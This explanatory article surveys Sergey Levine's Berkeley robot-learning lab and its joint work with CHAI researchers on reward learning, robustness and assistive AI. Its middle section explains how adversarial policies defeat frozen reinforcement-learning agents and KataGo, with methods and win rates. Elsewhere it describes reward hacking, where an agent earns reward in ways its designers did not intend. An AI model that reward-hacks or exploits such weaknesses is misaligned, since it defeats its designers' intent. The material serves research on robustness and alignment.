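# Sergey Levine's Robot Learning Lab at Berkeley and Its Work with AI Safety Researchers

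## The laboratories, the people and their formal ties

Sergey Levine is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how robots can learn from experience. His group, the Robotic AI and Learning Lab (RAIL), works mainly on making robots more capable. He has also written papers with Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, two Berkeley colleagues known for their work on AI safety, and with their students. In 2017, he and Dragan jointly won a $1.45 million AI safety grant. Much of this shared work is relevant to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its users or designers intend.

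### The three groups

Levine finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2014 and joined Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences in fall 2016, according to *Sergey Levine*, a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA. Before joining the department, Levine held a postdoctoral position at Berkeley with the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, according to the wiki article *Sergey Levine*. One long-running aim of Levine's research is to train a single neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements, with no hand-written program in between. *Sergey Levine*, a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, listed 454 conference papers under Levine's name by early 2026. They include work on a robot that learns to walk in 20 minutes and a fleet of robots that sorts office waste, and more recently on language models and the design of DNA sequences.

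The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) began in 2016 under Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for its launch, nearly four times the sum that Dragan and Levine won the following year. Open Philanthropy wanted an academic center for AI safety so that researchers could more easily learn about the subject and perhaps build careers in it. Its list of possible topics included how to infer human values from text and video, and how to account for people's inconsistency and limited ability to calculate. Seven co-investigators and collaborators joined Russell at the start, including Abbeel, Dragan, and professors at Cornell and Michigan, so CHAI is a network across several universities as well as a Berkeley center.

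Dragan founded and runs the InterACT Lab, which studies how robots and other AI agents work with people. A robot's plan may work badly around people because they react to what the robot does, so the lab's algorithms account for the person as well as the task. Dragan also helped found Berkeley AI Research, the umbrella organization for the university's AI groups.

### Rewards, policies and what can go wrong

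Suppose that engineers want a robot arm to clear a kitchen table. They could write out every movement by hand. In reinforcement learning they let the arm try things, score each attempt, and adjust the arm's behavior so that high-scoring attempts become more common. The rule that turns what the arm observes (here, a camera image) into its next movement is the policy, usually a neural network. The formula or learned model that produces the score is the reward function; it might give one point for every plate that leaves the table. Training searches for the policy π that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

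J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over everything that might happen when the arm follows π, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

This formula doesn't include what the engineers intended. They wanted the plates clean, whole and in the dishwasher, but they wrote a reward for an empty table, which is a misspecified objective. An arm that sweeps all the plates onto the floor earns the full reward faster than an arm that carries each plate to the sink. Earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking. Better training does not fix it, because a search that explores more of what the arm can do is more likely to find the sweep.

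Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior, instead of having engineers write one by hand. For example, engineers film a person clearing a table, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain what the person did. The person never drops a plate, so the inferred reward probably penalizes breakage, though nobody specified that. But many reward functions fit the same film, since someone who carries plates one at a time may care about the plates or may have a sore wrist.

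CHAI was founded on the idea that a machine should stay uncertain about what people want and treat their behavior as evidence of it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a student of Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, formalized this idea with them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to watch and learn from the person, who has a reason to teach it.

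The off-switch game, a 2017 follow-up, shows that a robot is more likely to let a person turn it off if it is uncertain about the value of an outcome, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People*. For example, the arm might be about to take away a half-full glass, and estimate a 70% chance that this is welcome (worth +1) and a 30% chance that it is unwelcome (worth −2). Going ahead is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the person stops it exactly when the glass should stay, the average is 0.7. Waiting has no advantage when the arm is already sure of the answer, and less advantage if the person makes mistakes.

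Levine and CHAI shared an interest in inverse reinforcement learning from the beginning. Open Philanthropy listed it first among CHAI's possible research topics, and GESDA's description of Levine's research includes scalable algorithms for it. For roboticists, inferring a reward avoids the work of writing one by hand for a task such as folding a towel. CHAI also values it as a safeguard, because a machine that treats a hand-written reward as final has no reason to accept correction.

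### Membership, supervision and committees

Levine could be connected with CHAI through membership of the center, joint supervision of a student, a seat on a thesis committee, or co-authorship. These ties differ in strength.

As of September 2026, Levine was not listed as faculty or an affiliate of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Its faculty included Abbeel and Dragan, and its affiliates included three other Berkeley professors with interests close to Levine's: Ken Goldberg, who works on robotics; Dawn Song, who works on deep learning and security; and Jacob Steinhardt, who works on making machine learning reliable. Levine's absence from the 2016 launch list means little, since he was only then joining the faculty. His absence ten years later is more significant, because CHAI uses the affiliate category broadly and includes philosophers, a sociologist and a complexity theorist.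 However, CHAI updates the page unevenly, and Hadfield-Menell's entry still lists his July 2021 start at MIT as upcoming.

The strongest tie on record is joint supervision, and it is with Dragan personally. Siddharth Reddy's doctoral thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), lists Dragan and Levine as co-chairs of its committee. In it, Reddy thanks both as advisors and the members of both InterACT and RAIL as labmates. Reddy first met Dragan and Levine in March 2017 at the department's visit days for prospective students, where they pitched a project on shared autonomy, in which a person and a software assistant control one machine together. That project became a chapter of the thesis. CHAI, however, does not list Reddy among its students or alumni, so a student co-supervised by a CHAI professor could complete a doctorate outside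 the center. The thesis acknowledges funders including the National Science Foundation, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and Berkeley DeepDrive, but not the 2017 safety grant.

The chairs of a thesis committee guide the research, while the other members have the smaller job of reading and approving the thesis. One of the two other members of Reddy's committee was Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had already written a paper with Reddy, Dragan and Levine on learning what people want. The acknowledgments mention AI alignment among the subjects Reddy had worked on with collaborators.

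Adam Gleave and Michael Dennis were doctoral students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Gleave from 2017 to 2023 and Dennis from 2016 to 2023. Both published with Levine and Russell on attacks against trained agents. CHAI names no supervisor for either, so their documented link to Levine is co-authorship rather than joint supervision. Joey Hong and Vivek Myers, whom CHAI does not list, have written repeatedly with Levine and Dragan since 2023. Shared students would be expected to publish this way, but co-authorship does not establish who supervised them.

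### Counting the joint papers

Co-authorship is the easiest tie to measure. The table below comes from a hand count of dblp entries that treats a preprint and its published version as one work, dated by the published version. The count omits everything before 2020 and part of 2020 itself, including that year's NeurIPS conference, so all the figures are minimums.

| Period | Levine with Dragan | Student co-author on the Dragan papers | Levine with Russell |
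|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 8 | Reddy on all 8 | 2 |
| 2023–2025 | 13 | Hong 6, Myers 5, Reddy 1, Marwa Abdulhai 1 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | | 3 |

Both columns omit some papers, but the gap between them is wide enough that adding those papers would not close it. Dennis's NeurIPS 2020 paper with Levine and Russell on generating training environments would raise Russell's total to four. The missing years also include the start of Reddy's work on shared autonomy, which would raise Dragan's total.

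Each of Levine's 21 works with Dragan was co-written with one of four junior researchers. Until 2022 the collaboration was, in effect, Reddy's doctoral work and projects that grew out of it. Hong and Myers then took it over, and it grew. No work in the count includes both Dragan and Russell, so Levine's work with CHAI's professors consisted of two separate collaborations. He worked with Dragan for years on people who use machines, and more briefly with Russell on agents under attack.

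Levine's work with Dragan and Russell is a small part of his output. Over the same period, dblp lists 267 conference papers by Levine. Dragan is a coauthor on 16 of them, or 6%, and Russell on two. Five more works with Dragan and one more with Russell were still preprints. These shares measure Levine's attention only roughly, since a senior professor's involvement in a paper can range from daily work to occasional advice, and Levine's name is on a great many papers.

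Counting everyone listed on CHAI's page would show more overlap, but the overlap would be harder to interpret. Scott Emmons, whose doctorate Russell advised, wrote a 2022 paper with Levine, without Russell, about what matters when an agent learns from stored data. Micah Carroll, a student of Dragan and Russell, joined Abdulhai, Dragan and Levine on a 2024 paper that defines deception in decision making. Abbeel, on CHAI's faculty since it began, still publishes with Levine on topics such as two-legged walking. Of these, only the deception paper is clearly about safety, so a coauthor from CHAI is weak evidence that a paper is about alignment.

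### Where the researchers went

Several of Levine's collaborators now work in AI safety or at a leading AI company. Gleave founded FAR AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, and Dennis is a researcher at Google DeepMind, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In mid-2025, Dragan was on leave from Berkeley to head AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, according to *Anca Dragan*, a speaker profile on Underline, a site for conference talks. She continued to publish with Levine, co-writing five papers in 2024 and four in 2025.

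According to his RoboBusiness conference biography, Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, a company launched in 2024 to develop general-purpose models and learning algorithms for robots.

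## Work with Stuart Russell's students on robust agents

Levine's papers with Russell are about robustness, which is how well an agent copes with the worst case rather than the average one. Adam Gleave and Michael Dennis led the early work. Gleave trained opponents that exploit the weaknesses of a finished agent. Dennis automated the design of training environments so that an agent meets hard situations before anyone uses it.

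### Opponents that exploit a fixed agent

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine learning model fail. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but the model names the wrong object. Researchers had similarly attacked reinforcement learning agents by altering the pixels they receive. Few real attackers have such access. A driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records by steering in front of it, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) asked whether an attacker could defeat an agent just by moving around in the same environment.

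They used simulated two-player games for which researchers at OpenAI had already trained humanoid robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a soccer penalty with a kicker and a goalie, and in Sumo Humans, two wrestlers each try to remain standing after the other falls. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. The OpenAI team had trained the robots through self-play, in which each agent trains against earlier versions of its opponent. Self-play ought to remove weaknesses, because an opponent that finds one keeps winning until the agent fixes it. Idealized forms of self-play lead to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. In games like these, where one side's win is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit a player at equilibrium.

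The attack begins by freezing one player, the victim, so that it no longer learns. Gleave and colleagues considered this realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it. Once the victim is fixed, its reactions are simply part of how the environment behaves, and the two-player game becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the other player:

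T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), where a_ν ~ π_ν(· | s)

Here s is the state of the game, a_α is the attacking player's action, and a_ν is the victim's action, which comes from its fixed policy π_ν. T gives the probabilities of the next state in the two-player game, and T_α gives them from the attacking player's point of view. The researchers then trained a new opponent, the adversary, from scratch, rewarding it for a win and penalizing it for a loss or a draw. The adversary could play the victim as often as needed but could not see the victim's network weights. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores and used 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

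The table below gives win rates from slides by Gleave and colleagues. For games with several victims, the figures are for the victim against which the adversary had its median advantage over the best self-play opponent.

| Game | Self-play opponent's win rate | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% |

The adversaries won without playing well. In You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, they never stood up. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Gleave said that the goalie "just fell over and wriggled around on the ground", and that the kicker then failed to kick the ball. A sumo wrestler that falls loses at once, so in the sumo game the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three sumo victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the adversary, but against the other two the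 adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

To test whether any strange opponent would confuse the victims, the researchers tried one that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, so strangeness alone was not enough. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%, which means the kicker often failed on its own. The adversary's 93% in that game is therefore less impressive than it looks, and You Shall Not Pass is the clearest example of the attack working.

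The most informative test also gave its clearest result in this game. The researchers replaced the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a constant, so that the runner could no longer see the blocker. The ordinary blocker's win rate then rose from 47% to 78%. Against the adversary, however, the runner won 99% of games when blinded, compared with 14% when it could see. The adversary had therefore been winning because the sight of its contorted body made the runner fall, not because it physically obstructed the runner.

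These results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats the sighted runner, the blinded runner beats the adversary, the ordinary blocker beats the blinded runner, and the sighted runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker. Self-play works best when players can be ranked from weakest to strongest, so this loop may explain why self-play didn't remove the weakness. The adversary's success also proves that the runner and blocker had not reached a Nash equilibrium, since the blocker had a better strategy available.

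Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to exploit when its opponent controls more dimensions of what the victim observes. They compared Sumo Humans, where the opponent's joint positions take up 24 dimensions, with Sumo Ants, a four-legged version of the same game where they take up 15. The adversary won far less often in Sumo Ants. This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

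The obvious fix is to train the victim further against the adversary that beats it. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes training the runner for another 20 million steps, with half of the episodes against the adversary and half against an ordinary blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from about 87% to about 10%, but the runner became somewhat worse at normal play, with the ordinary blocker's win rate rising from 48% to 57%. When the runner trained against the adversary alone, it forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker.

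The researchers then attacked the retrained runner in the same way. The new adversary won 88% of games against it and 76% against the original runner. Unlike the first adversary, it won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up. Gleave took this as a sign that the runner had become more robust, since an opponent could no longer make it fall without touching it. That is a real improvement, but the runner was still easy to beat because retraining had protected it only against the first adversary, not against new ones trained the same way.

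Gleave and colleagues presented the work both as a contribution to reinforcement learning and as safety research. The paper is mostly about the robustness and security of trained agents. In the article for a wider audience, Gleave cited fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles and a trading failure that cost Knight Capital $460 million. The slides make a closer link to alignment: when engineers train a policy on a learned reward model, the policy is in effect an adversary of that model. Training searches for behavior that the model scores too highly, much as training in the experiments found a pose that the runner's policy handled badly. That would be reward hacking, although the experiments included no learned reward model.

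Gleave later applied the attack to Go, where programs play far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, the strongest public Go program, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a trick that a human expert learned and used against several programs. Levine and Russell were coauthors, credited with "guidance and general feedback". KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training, but after further training the adversary again won 47% of games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), whose coauthors included Gleave but not Levine, tested three defenses: training on hand-picked positions, nine rounds of alternating attack and defense,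 and a different network architecture. New adversaries beat all three. One that used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the nine-round program won 81% of games against it, though more search made the program harder to beat. Anecdotal evidence suggests the weakness may have outlasted these efforts. In an August 2026 livestream, the Go champion Ke Jie said that people could beat the best programs with deliberately chaotic moves, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026).

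### Designing environments by regret

Attacking a finished agent reveals weaknesses that engineers must then repair. They could instead train the agent on a wide range of hard situations from the start, but listing those situations by hand is slow, and they will miss some. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020), which Russell and Levine co-authored, proposed giving part of this job to an algorithm. Engineers supply an environment with some settings left open, such as where the walls go in a maze, and the algorithm chooses the settings. The paper called this problem unsupervised environment design.

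Two older methods did something similar. Domain randomization picks the settings at random, which rarely produces anything as structured as a corridor. Minimax training uses a second learner to pick the settings on which the agent scores worst. That learner can wall off the goal, which makes the maze impossible to solve, so the agent learns nothing from it.

The group's own algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three learners together. The protagonist is the agent that the engineers want to use. The antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same mazes, and the environment designer builds them. After both agents have attempted a maze θ, the algorithm calculates

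Regret = U_θ(antagonist) − U_θ(protagonist)

where U_θ is an agent's return, its total discounted reward in that maze. Regret properly means how much more reward the best possible policy would have earned, and the antagonist's return stands in for that unknown best. The environment designer and the antagonist both maximize regret, while the protagonist maximizes the negative of regret. Neither agent can affect the other's score in a given maze, so in practice each agent tries to maximize its own return.

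Suppose the designer builds an impossible maze. Both agents earn 0, so the regret is 0. In a solvable maze, the antagonist might earn 0.9 and the protagonist 0.2, for a regret of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The designer therefore earns more by building the solvable maze. Under minimax training, it would earn the negative of the protagonist's return, which is 0 for the impossible maze and −0.2 for the solvable one, so it would build the impossible one.

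The designer also earns nothing for a maze that is too easy, because both agents do equally well. It does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. For example, if agents earn more for reaching the goal quickly, the antagonist might earn 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one. If the protagonist fails at both, the short maze gives the higher regret. Once the protagonist has learned to solve short mazes, the designer has to build harder ones, which creates a curriculum without an engineer having to write it.

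#### What the theory guarantees

Dennis and colleagues proved that, under two conditions, the protagonist ends up with a minimax-regret policy, the policy whose worst-case regret is as small as possible:

min over π_P of max over π_A and θ of [U_θ(π_A) − U_θ(π_P)]

Here π_P is the protagonist's policy and π_A the antagonist's. The three learners must be at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing alone. The antagonist and the designer must also be unable to gain against the protagonist by changing together. Without this second condition, the group could show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

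One of their examples shows why minimizing regret can be better than maximizing the worst-case reward. Policy A earns 0 in both of two environments, while policy B earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximizing the worst-case reward leads to choosing A, which gives up a reward of 100 to avoid a loss of 1. A's largest regret is 100 and B's is 1, so minimizing the largest regret leads to choosing B. Averages can also mislead. In another example, one policy always succeeds and earns 75, while five others average 80 but don't succeed everywhere. Maximizing the average reward leads to choosing one of those five.

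The group proved a general version of this. If every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then a minimax-regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible. The first condition means that the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the variation in reward within either class. Many real tasks would not meet it. For instance, a robot that clears most of a table has neither clearly succeeded nor clearly failed.

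#### How well it worked

In the main experiments, the designer placed the agent, the goal and then the walls on a small grid, and the agent could see only part of the grid at a time. The researchers then tested the trained agents, without further training, on layouts they had never seen. All the methods handled the simplest layouts, although minimax training did worse on one with many obstacles. PAIRED did clearly better on the harder ones. In a hand-designed labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, against 10% for minimax training and 0% for domain randomization. In a second maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in only 18% of trials, and the others in none.

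In a second experiment, a designer pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. At full strength, the minimax designer drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's designer kept the task possible, and the resulting policy performed better with unfamiliar weights and friction levels.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that the theory assumes an equilibrium that training may never reach. The regret is also only an estimate. If the antagonist has not yet learned to solve a certain kind of maze, both agents score 0 there, and the designer earns no more reward for building it than for building an impossible one. To reduce noise, the researchers had each agent attempt a maze several times and compared the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average.

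PAIRED also varies only the environment, but Gleave's attacks had shown that an agent's opponents matter too. MAESTRO, a later method for two-player games, chooses the environment and the opponent as a pair, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). Training that varies only one of the two could miss an opponent that is dangerous only in some environments.

Dennis and colleagues presented PAIRED mainly as a general reinforcement learning method, with safety as one of its uses. They listed better transfer to new tasks and more complex behavior among its benefits. In their broader impact statement, they argued that many risks from AI come from systems acting unexpectedly in situations their designers had not considered, and that the method could reveal such cases before deployment. They also warned that more capable agents could improve automated weapons. The Berkeley Existential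 Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, supported the work with a gift, and Google Research paid for the computing.

PAIRED takes the reward function as given, so it does not help with a misspecified objective. A robot arm rewarded for an empty table could learn to sweep the plates onto the floor in every kitchen.

### Learning from stored data

Scott Emmons worked with Eysenbach, Ilya Kostrikov and Levine on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior and cannot try anything new. Many offline methods estimate how good each situation is from the estimated value of the situation that follows. *RvS* (2021) studies a simpler approach, which the group named reinforcement learning via supervised learning. A network receives a situation and an outcome, such as a goal or a total reward, and learns to predict the action in the record. To use it, engineers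 specify the outcome they want.

A plain two-layer network did about as well as far more complex methods in every set of environments the group considered. Its performance depended heavily on its size and on which outcome information it received. The approach was comparatively weak when the recorded behavior was random. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) names RvS in its full title as one of the methods that fail in stochastic environments, where outcomes depend partly on chance. If a record includes a reckless bet that happened to pay off, a network asked for a high reward may copy the bet.

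Emmons and colleagues offered their findings as a field guide for practitioners, and their abstract does not mention safety. RvS is general reinforcement learning research, even though its lead author came from CHAI.

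## Work with Anca Dragan on learning from and assisting people

Levine's papers with Dragan deal with machines that must help a person without knowing in advance what that person wants, whereas his papers with Russell take the reward function as given. In the work with Dragan, the earliest method infers the person's intention from how they use the controls, a later one uses their answers to questions about imagined behavior, and the most recent is designed to help without inferring their goal.

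### Sharing control of one machine

Someone landing a drone may know exactly where its camera should point but struggle to steer. Software can steer well, but it has to work out what the person wants to film. Earlier shared autonomy systems inferred the goal from the person's input, but they usually had to be given a model of how the machine moves, the set of possible goals, and a model of how a person pursuing each goal would act. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) dropped all three requirements.

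Their assistant receives the machine's sensor readings and the person's command as a single input. A neural network uses this input to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward expected if the machine takes action a in situation s. Part of the reward comes from a fixed formula that penalizes what is dangerous whatever the goal, such as speed and tilt. The rest is feedback on whether the attempt succeeded. The person's command helps predict which actions will succeed, so the network learns to use it as a clue to the person's intention and doesn't need a list of possible goals.

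The assistant could simply take the action with the highest Q. But people steer by watching what their own commands do, and if the machine keeps ignoring them, their commands get worse. The assistant therefore takes the action closest to the person's command among those it values highly enough:

action = the a most similar to aʰ, among all a with Q′(s, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s, a*)

Here aʰ is the person's command and a* is the action with the highest Q. Q′ is Q minus the lowest Q in that situation, so the worst action always scores 0. The tolerance α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the assistant always takes the action it estimates is best. At α = 1 every action qualifies, so the assistant always follows the person's command.

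Suppose a spacecraft has three options. The network assigns a value of 8 to "engine on, steer left", 5 to "engine off, steer left", and −2 to "engine off, steer right". Subtracting the lowest value gives 10, 7 and 0. The person commands "engine off, steer right". With α = 0.6, an action needs a value of at least (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 4, so the commanded action is ruled out and both left-steering options qualify. The assistant picks "engine off, steer left", which matches the commanded engine setting. With α = 0.2, the minimum rises to 8, and only "engine on, steer left" qualifies.

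Reddy and colleagues tried this on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags that the assistant can't see. They began with simulated pilots. One with slow reactions landed successfully in 15% of games alone and 29% with the assistant, and its crash rate fell from 75% to 19%. Without a pilot, the assistant rarely crashed but succeeded in only 3% of games, because it didn't know where to land.

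Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with the assistant, at α = 0.6. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help. With help, each also had more successful landings, but more crashes, than the assistant playing alone. Participants found the assistant useful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and thought it stabilized the craft too much, which slowed the descent. The researchers had made the spacecraft's legs sturdier because the standard game was too hard for people.

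In the second study, four people had to land a real quadrotor on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects, such as a red chair. The assistant knew where the pad was but not which object the person had been told to film. People rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the assistant. Reddy and colleagues called this evidence mainly anecdotal because of the small sample. The study also tested less of the method than the game did, because the researchers set α to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise. The person and the assistant therefore took turns at full control, and the assistant never adjusted the person's commands.

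The paper presents the method as a proof of concept for assistive machines and makes no claim about AI safety. But the method bears on the safety question of when a machine should overrule its user. Here that depends on α and on the accuracy of Q. If the network wrongly assigns a low value to a sensible command, the assistant will override it.

People also steer badly because they misunderstand the machine. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) modeled a person's errors as good decisions based on mistaken beliefs about dynamics, the rules by which actions change the situation. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example. The researchers first observed someone performing tasks with known rewards and inferred what beliefs about the dynamics would make the person's actions sensible. In a new task, their method uses those beliefs to work out where the person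 expected a command to take the machine, then chooses the action that actually leads there. Many sets of beliefs can explain the same behavior, so the researchers used several training tasks or favored beliefs close to the truth. In a Lunar Lander study with 12 participants, the inferred beliefs explained people's actions better than the game's real physics did, and the researchers could use them to assist players. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that assumes people understand the machine can also mistake a misunderstanding for a preference. In a simulated grid world, correcting for the mistaken beliefs let the algorithm recover accurate rewards.

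### Asking about imagined behavior

A person can also teach a machine what they want by scoring its behavior. The scores train a reward model, a network that predicts how the person would score new behavior. If the person scores only what the agent has already done, a self-driving car, for example, would have to drive off the road before the person could give that a low score. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), in which the person scores hypothetical behavior that the agent has not carried out. The paper's stated aim is to align an agent's behavior with a user's objectives. Reddy did the work as an intern at DeepMind, and the coauthors included Shane Legg and Jan Leike.

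ReQueST needs a model of the agent's possible starting situations and a dynamics model that predicts the result of each action. The researchers trained both on records of random exploration. They also gave the reward model a few imperfect demonstrations to start from. The algorithm then generates short imagined sequences of behavior, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four networks learn to predict the labels, and the average of their predictions serves as the reward model. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied, and an agent acts in the real environment only after that, using the learned models to plan.

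To compose a question, the algorithm searches for a sequence τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is how likely the sequence is under the learned models, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. J scores how useful the question would be, and the algorithm uses four versions of it:

- **Uncertainty:** the four networks disagree about the labels.
- **High predicted reward:** the model thinks the behavior is excellent. If the user disagrees, the question has exposed an opportunity for reward hacking.
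- **Low predicted reward:** the model thinks the behavior is terrible. These questions supply examples of unsafe states, which are otherwise rare.
- **Novelty:** the behavior is unlike anything the user has labeled.

One experiment used a flat map with a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the corner far from the trap. In testing, it started near the trap and had to go around it. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods could query the user only about behavior from the training environment. They did not learn to recognize any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's queries also corrected an early case of reward hacking. The reward model had initially learned from the demonstrations to reward moving up and to the right, even beyond the goal. ReQueST queried the simulated user about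 the far corner, and the user labeled it neutral.

This contrast shows that the mechanism works, but the benefit is usually smaller. The researchers designed the map so that an agent in training would rarely encounter the trap, and they gave ReQueST a hand-written dynamics model. When they tested the reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse.

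Car Racing, a top-down video game, was a harder test because the algorithm had to learn its dynamics model from images. ReQueST's agent earned more reward than the others even though training and testing conditions were the same. The comparison methods rarely left the road, so they collected few examples of what to avoid. Leaving out the low-reward questions hurt ReQueST most in this game.

In all these experiments, a program that knew the true reward simulated the user without making mistakes. Random exploration could take the agent into unsafe states before the questions began, although Reddy and colleagues suggested using safe expert demonstrations instead. They also acknowledged that people may be unable to judge behavior in very complex tasks, such as running a public transit system.

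*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later replaced the simulated user with people. The team included Legg and Leike but none of the Berkeley authors. Its agent collects apples in a three-dimensional arena and can fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall, to supply data for the dynamics model. Drawing curves to score imagined clips took another 10 hours. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, and the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. The contractors' own falls were the main obstacle to reducing the number further.

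This is good evidence that the method can work with real feedback, at least in a game. It also shows how hard it is to remove hand-written rewards. The contractors' curves rewarded being close to an apple, so an agent maximizing them would have stood beside one forever, and Rahtz and colleagues had to add a programmed bonus for eating the apple.

### Helping without inferring a goal

Both approaches can fail if the machine misjudges what the person wants. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues, including Levine and Dragan, instead trained an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens next. For example, an assistant can increase empowerment by moving a box out of a doorway, without knowing which room the person wants to enter.

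The measure uses mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

Empowerment = E[I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …], where Iₜ = I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the current situation, and s⁺ is a situation some random number of steps later. Suppose a person is equally likely to take the left or the right door, and each leads to a different room. The choice determines which room they end up in, so I is 1 bit. If both doors lead to the same room, I is 0. The group called its version effective empowerment because it depends on what the person actually does, whereas most earlier work used the most influence a person could have. Someone who always takes the left door therefore scores 0 even when both doors are open, because their choice is already predictable.

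Calculating this directly is impractical in large environments, so the assistant learns to estimate it. One network is given a situation and both parties' actions, and learns to distinguish the situations that actually followed from unrelated ones. A second network does the same without the person's action. If the first predicts the future much better than the second, the person's action mattered. The difference between their scores becomes the assistant's reward, which the assistant learns to maximize through ordinary reinforcement learning. Training cycles through collecting experience with the person, updating the networks, and updating the assistant.

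Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and what people want. If the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√Empowerment ≤ (β/e) × the person's average reward

where β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. However, the proof assumes that the person could eventually reach every situation and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. The average runs over all those goals, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the assistant helps with the particular goal someone has today.

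The group tested the assistant with simulated people. In a grid world where it moved blocks out of a person's way, it matched an earlier empowerment method with two blocks and clearly beat it with more. In the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random, 39 for one that inferred the person's reward, and 5 for the earlier empowerment method. It also scored highest in the other two kitchens. These results are weaker evidence against inferring rewards than they seem, because the version tested never clearly beat random actions and a better inference method might have done much better.

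An assistant that infers a person's goal can pursue it directly, but if the inference is wrong, it will pursue the wrong goal just as directly. An empowering assistant avoids that error but never uses what the person has plainly shown they want. CHAI's founding idea, that a machine should treat behavior as evidence of preferences, is closer to the goal-inference approach.

#### Applying the idea to programming

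Coding assistants often write a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained language models to write the predictable part and stop at the next real decision. Levine and Dragan were again coauthors, and Open Philanthropy, which had funded CHAI's launch, helped fund the work.

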